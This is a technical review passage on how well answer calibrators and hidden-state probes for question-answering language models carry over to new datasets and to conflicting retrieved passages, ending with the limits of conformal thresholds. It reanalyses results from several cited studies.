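The 2022 reader was right on 80% of the questions used to train its calibrator and on 52% of the test questions. Suppose that nothing else differed. By Bayes' rule, one then multiplies the odds of the calibrator's output $\hat p$ by the ratio of the new odds of a correct answer to the old ones:

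$$\frac{\hat p'}{1-\hat p'}=\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\cdot\frac{0.52/0.48}{0.80/0.20}\approx 0.27\cdot\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

An output of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which the correction lowers to 1.08 to 1, so the output should become 0.52. An output of 0.50 should become 0.21, and one of 0.95 should become 0.84. Pham Van and Tran apply this correction to the share of right contexts, and here it is applied to the share of right answers.

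AUROC stays the same, but a system that should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong would have to raise its confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.79. At the old threshold, it would give many answers that are probably wrong.

This may partly explain why the original calibrator did worse than generation probability on unaltered questions, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. The reader model had probably memorised many answers to the calibrator's training questions and gave them with unusually high probability. Right answers to new questions would then look different from right answers in the training data, but the correction assumes they look the same.

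### Three ways of making a conflict

Chen and colleagues then retrained the calibrator to follow their rule of abstaining whenever passages conflict. They built three kinds of conflict, always starting from questions that the reader answered correctly:

- **Substitution.** They reused the random substitutions from their main experiment, with half of the relevant passages changed.
- **Ambiguous questions.** They searched for passages on different readings of a question from AmbigQA and combined the results evenly. In an example from their talk, the first *Harry Potter* film came out on 4 November 2001 if one counts the London premiere and on 16 November if one counts the general release.
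- **Different years.** For questions from the SituatedQA dataset, whose answers change over time, they ran the same search on Wikipedia as it stood in 2018 and in 2021 and combined the results.

Each test set contains every question twice, once with its original passages, where the calibrator should accept the answer, and once with conflicting passages, where it should abstain. The tests used about 2,500 questions for substitution, 448 for ambiguity and 55 for different years, plus 8,700 unaltered questions. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The training sizes for conflicts are numbers of pairs, each with an original and a conflicting version.

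| Score or training data | Training size | Unaltered questions | Substitution | Ambiguous questions | Different years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | – | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calibrator, no conflicts | 80,000 | 62.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 22.1 |
| Calibrator, substitution | 36,000 pairs | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 | 51.1 |
| Calibrator, ambiguous questions | 5,000 pairs | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
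| Calibrator, different years | 1,500 pairs | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 | 57.4 |
| Calibrator, all three | 42,500 pairs | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 | 72.5 |

Each calibrator scored very well on the kind of conflict it was trained on (98.6, 87.9 and 92.9%). But the one trained on substitution scored only 13.6% on ambiguous questions, hardly more than generation probability did. Its near-perfect score on substitution probably came from detecting traces of the editing, such as a song title where a football team should be. Passages from a real search have no such traces.

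Calibrators trained on the two smaller sets transferred better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the realism of those sets. They may be right, since both calibrators did better on substitution than the substitution calibrator did on either of the smaller sets. But the best transfer, from ambiguous questions to different years, could also be explained by how the conflicts were made. Chen and colleagues created both kinds by merging the results of two searches and favouring passages that contained one of the answers, so a calibrator could learn to detect merged search results without detecting that they disagree.

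Training on all three kinds gave the best average, but the joint calibrator scored only 54.5% on ambiguous questions, compared with 87.9% for the calibrator trained only on those questions. Substitutions made up about 85% of the joint calibrator's training pairs, so the other two patterns had less influence on the trees. A more even mixture might have done better, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

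None of the retrained calibrators beat generation probability on unaltered questions. The average also weights the 55 questions on different years as heavily as the 8,700 unaltered ones. The ambiguous-question calibrator led the joint one by 7 points on those 55 questions, but with so few, the difference could be chance.

### Why some scores are far below 50%

The original calibrator's score of 4.5% on ambiguous questions is puzzling because it is so far below 50%. Half of each conflict set should get an answer, so a system that always answers, or never does, would score 50%. So would a calibrator that ignored the conflict, because it would make the same decision on both versions of a question. Taken literally, the 4.5% means that the calibrator rejected almost every clean example and accepted almost every conflicting one, and that reversing its decisions would have given a score of 95.5%.

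Scores this low are not believable, so they probably don't measure what the description suggests. But Chen and colleagues repeat in their talk slides that half the examples have a conflict and that they report "binary classification accuracy". Neither the slides nor the paper explains the low scores.

The conflict columns may count only the conflicting versions, in which case 4.5% is the share of conflicts on which the calibrator abstained. Alternatively, a question may count as correct only if the calibrator gets both versions right, in which case a calibrator that ignores conflicts would score 0. Both are interpretations of the figures that the paper does not state.

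The arithmetic gives some support for both. Five of the six scores on ambiguous questions correspond to whole numbers out of 448, such as 20 for the original calibrator. If the total were 896, all five counts would have to be even, which has about a 1 in 32 chance of happening. For different years, all six scores fit a total of 84, which matches neither the 55 questions nor the 110 examples in the paper.

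The choice of reading affects how the calibrators compare. If only conflicts count, a calibrator can raise its score by abstaining more often on all questions. The calibrators trained on ambiguous questions and different years had the lowest scores on unaltered questions, so some of their apparent transfer could come from abstaining more often overall. If a calibrator has to be right on both versions of a question, abstaining more often on everything does not help, and the transfer is real.

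Either way, the drop from 98.6% to 13.6% remains. Both figures come from the same calibrator under the same scoring, but on different kinds of conflict. What it had learned about one kind helped little with the other.

The even split between conflicting and clean inputs could also make a calibrator's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice, where conflicts may be much rarer. Suppose a calibrator flags 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs. With an even split, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only one input in ten has a conflict, 50% are correct.

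### Unfamiliar passages and questions

The idea of training a calibrator for unfamiliar data predates the work on conflicting evidence. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used the early language model BERT, trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They tested the model on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets it had not seen. Their calibrator was a random forest with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities.

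The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets. In the third row, the calibrator's training data included an unfamiliar dataset other than the one in the test.

| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
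| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model's own probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different data. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on other data. The calibrator had almost no advantage when the test contained only SQuAD or only unfamiliar data, so much of its benefit came from distinguishing the two. Without passage length, a feature that differs greatly between datasets, the calibrator could answer only 51.7% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

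Similarity between datasets also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and each helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, combined 17 simple features with the average of the model's hidden states, the kind of feature that Chen and colleagues later adopted. Seven of the simple features are those above, and the other ten come from repeated runs with random parts of the model switched off. A calibrator trained with all of these features on SQuAD and HotpotQA made the correct decision 67.4% of the time on those datasets and only slightly less often, 65.4%, on four others.

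The calibrator did much worse on adversarial versions of SQuAD, a test that resembles a conflict. These versions add a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is not one. When trained on such examples, the calibrator made correct decisions on 61.4% of new ones, compared with 53.8% when trained on ordinary questions. The 17 simple features alone gave 52.4% with either training set. Hidden states therefore helped with misleading sentences mainly when the training data contained such sentences.

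Zhang and colleagues also plotted the averaged hidden states. A straight line could almost separate one dataset from another, but right and wrong answers were much harder to separate. A calibrator that takes these states as input can therefore easily learn which dataset a question comes from and how often the model is right on that dataset, but this information is useless or misleading on a new dataset.

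A model's own probabilities are also sensitive to changes in the input. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the format of a multiple-choice question was important for good calibration, and that adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved it. But they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied benchmark. A trained calibrator cannot adjust to changes in accuracy, because its scores reflect a share of right answers fixed during training.

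### Probes on new datasets

Results for probes on the hidden states of newer models seem to contradict each other. Some papers report good transfer, while others, including one by Orgad and colleagues (2025), found that probes rarely beat untrained scores on new datasets. In a much larger comparison, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data.

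The table shows how well each score picks out the answers to reject, on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing the correct answers and 0 is no better than chance. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three short-answer datasets. The probes read the hidden states of either a middle layer or the last one.

| Training data | Llama: middle layer | Llama: last layer | Gemma: middle layer | Gemma: last layer |
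|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Generation probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. Both probes did worse than generation probability in every row but the first. Only one of the eleven trained methods beat it on short answers from an unfamiliar dataset, by 0.59 to 0.57, and only when trained on the most similar data.

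On datasets with long answers, such as summaries, generation probability was no better than chance, and probes trained on other datasets were barely better. The middle-layer probe's score for Llama fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

These results suggest that the link between features and correctness changes from one kind of data to another. When Stacey and colleagues trained a simple probe on each kind of data separately, it still worked, so the hidden states contained information about correctness. But the direction that separated right from wrong answers in one kind of data did not separate them in another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached the same conclusion by comparing probes trained on different tasks. The probes had little similarity and relied on largely different features, and a mixture of several probes did not transfer reliably either.

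Some of the loss comes from how the answers were graded. Under the automatic measure used in the table, Llama's middle-layer probe kept 73% of its score with the most similar training data and 51% with the least similar. When a language model graded the answers, the probe kept 81% and 66%.

Differences in testing also explain much of the disagreement between papers. Stacey and colleagues found that 54% of the papers they surveyed tested only one type of shift and 46% left out strong untrained scores. A probe can look robust if the new dataset is close to the old one, or if nobody compares it with generation probability.

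In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, particularly in maths, but not consistently from factual questions to maths. Transfer also depends on the answering model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. For a Llama model, the probes beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the probes did worse than that baseline on average on new datasets.

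### A probe that transfers better

The most encouraging recent result comes from Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts. For example, if wrong answers in the training data happen to be longer, a probe can predict errors from length, which may not work on other data.

They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each word followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so the probe could not predict this from the answer alone or the word alone. The table compares these probes with ordinary ones, which predict directly whether the answer is right. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, and the figures are AUROC.

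| Model | TriviaQA: ordinary | TriviaQA: added word | HaluEval: ordinary | HaluEval: added word | PopQA: ordinary | PopQA: added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The new probes did better than ordinary probes in five of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets. For Gemma and Llama, they did so despite being slightly or clearly worse on TriviaQA. We would expect this pattern if ordinary probes gain from shortcuts that work only on their own dataset. These results are good evidence that at least part of the signal in the hidden states is not specific to one dataset.

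The explanation is less certain than the result. Bhandari and colleagues write that their design removes shortcuts based on the answer alone, but it does so only for a probe that cannot combine features of the answer with the word "True" or "False" that follows it. If longer answers are more often wrong, a probe can still learn that "False" fits a long answer and "True" a short one. Their best probes were small neural networks, which can learn such a rule. The gain may instead come from the position of the hidden state. After processing "True" or "False", the model may have begun to compare the word with the answer, and an ordinary probe at the end of the answer cannot detect that comparison. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the labels and the position at the same time.

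The probes were also sensitive to a small change in format. When the team removed the added word and applied the same probes to the end of the answer, the probes still worked for Gemma, but performed close to chance for Llama and not significantly better than chance for Qwen.

An AUROC between 0.57 and 0.74 would not be enough for most uses, and the paper mainly compares its probe with other probes rather than with generation probability. The team also removed the passages that come with HaluEval's questions, so the result provides no evidence about conflicting documents, where a probe has to cope with false text as well as new questions.

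### More varied training data

Stacey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that varied training data helps, because they kept the number of examples constant. Moving from one other dataset on the same task to several datasets raised the middle-layer probe's score from 0.26 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.35 for Gemma. Training on several datasets from a different task also worked better than training on a single dataset from the same task. The findings were similar with two or four times as many examples, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

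The low ECE that Khanmohammadi and colleagues achieved on MMLU after training on a mixture of other datasets also fits this pattern.

There is less evidence on conflicts. Joint training in 2022 raised the average but left a large gap on ambiguous questions, and NOVA's gains on new datasets came mostly from conflicts that a language model had written the same way as the training conflicts. *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained answering models on four situations: the passage conflicts with what the model knows, only the passage is useful, only the model's knowledge is useful, or neither is. Models trained on all four had the best average over seven datasets, five of them new.

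But that comparison favours the full training set, because the correct response in the fourth situation is to abstain, and the rival training methods had not taught their models to do so. The team also created every conflict the same way, by having a language model propose a different answer and putting that answer into the passage. The test therefore shows transfer to new questions, but not to a new kind of conflict.

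A more demanding test would reserve one kind of conflict for evaluation, as the 2022 experiment did with its separate calibrators. For example, a calibrator trained on edited passages, outdated pages and ambiguous questions could be tested on forum jokes or disagreements between studies. A good score on a random split of the training data is little evidence that a calibrator can handle kinds of conflict it wasn't trained on.

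### Labelled examples from the new setting

If only the share of right answers has changed, a small number of labelled answers is enough to correct the calibrator's readings. With 100 labelled answers and a true accuracy of 52%, the estimated accuracy will usually fall between 42% and 62%. The correction would then move a reading of 0.80 to between 0.42 and 0.62, which is imprecise but much better than leaving it at 0.80.

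The same sample is too small to teach a calibrator about a new type of conflict. If one question in ten involves a conflict, 100 random answers include about ten examples. Searching for conflicts and labelling those would be better, followed by a correction for their overrepresentation in the sample. The 2022 calibrator for different years needed only 1,500 pairs to reach 92.9% on its own type of conflict, so a specialised calibrator need not require much data, but the type of conflict must be known in advance.

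Developers who can retrain the answering model can sometimes do better by training it than by training a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues tried both with 2,000 examples from the dataset they later tested on. Adding the examples to the model's training data and using its own probability worked better than training a calibrator on them, and the model's accuracy on SearchQA rose from 18% to 60%. When the examples came from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one tested on, training a calibrator worked better. Many developers can't retrain the model they use, so they have to rely on a calibrator in either case.

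### Simpler features and a safe fallback

A calibrator with fewer features has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one dataset, but the evidence that it transfers better is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained calibrators on SQuAD and HotpotQA, the one using 17 simple features lost little accuracy on new data, but the one using hidden states was still more accurate there. On adversarial passages, the calibrator using simple features lost no accuracy because it had hardly worked before the shift.

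Simplifying a probe can hurt its performance. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden states to 16 dimensions. The probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HaluEval, but was no longer significantly better than chance on PopQA. But the simplest probe they tried, which uses only the difference between two averages, was the best one for Qwen on PopQA (0.67 against 0.57 for the neural network). It had been the worst on TriviaQA, so nobody would have chosen it from those results.

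The choice of hidden state makes a more reliable difference. Stacey and colleagues found that middle layers transferred better than the last layer, and that averaging over all the tokens of an answer worked better than using only the final token. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, the averaged probe scored 0.25 and the final-token probe 0.09. On familiar data they were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.57), so tests there would not have revealed this difference either.

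They also propose a fallback that measures how far an input lies from the training data and relies more on generation probability as the distance grows. On short answers from unfamiliar datasets, it scored between 0.57 and 0.64, about as well as generation probability alone, and on familiar data it scored slightly better than the probe. The method currently needs a batch of questions at once because it works with ranks.

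This fallback could be a poor choice when documents conflict. Generation probability is often too high after a model has read a false page, so when a conflict is unfamiliar, the system would fall back on the score that the calibrator was supposed to repair. If the system can recognise that a conflict is unfamiliar, it might do better to abstain or ask for more evidence.

### What conformal methods can guarantee

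Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee, whatever the quality of the score. One version limits how many wrong answers get through. Take $n$ wrong answers from a labelled sample, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use as the threshold the score at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The system then accepts a new wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, with 99 wrong answers and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold.

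The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new wrong answer with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. This holds if all the wrong answers are independent draws from the same source. It also holds if only the share of right answers changes, because the wrong answers still come from that source.

Even then, the guarantee limits only the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold. The error rate among the answers a user sees still depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass. If the model is right 80% of the time, 4% of the answers the user sees are wrong, but this rises to 13% if the model is right only 52% of the time.

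A new type of conflict breaks the assumption. If false pages produce wrong answers that score as high as right ones, 60% of the wrong answers pass instead of 10%, and the method gives no warning. Some versions reweight the sample to allow for changed inputs, but they need an estimate of how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed, and they assume that the features still predict correctness in the same way.

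The guarantee also holds only on average across all wrong answers. If a fifth of wrong answers come from conflicts, half of those could pass while every other error is caught, and the overall pass rate for wrong answers would still be 10%. Protecting users against conflicts would require a separate threshold, set using a labelled sample of conflicts similar to those the system will encounter.
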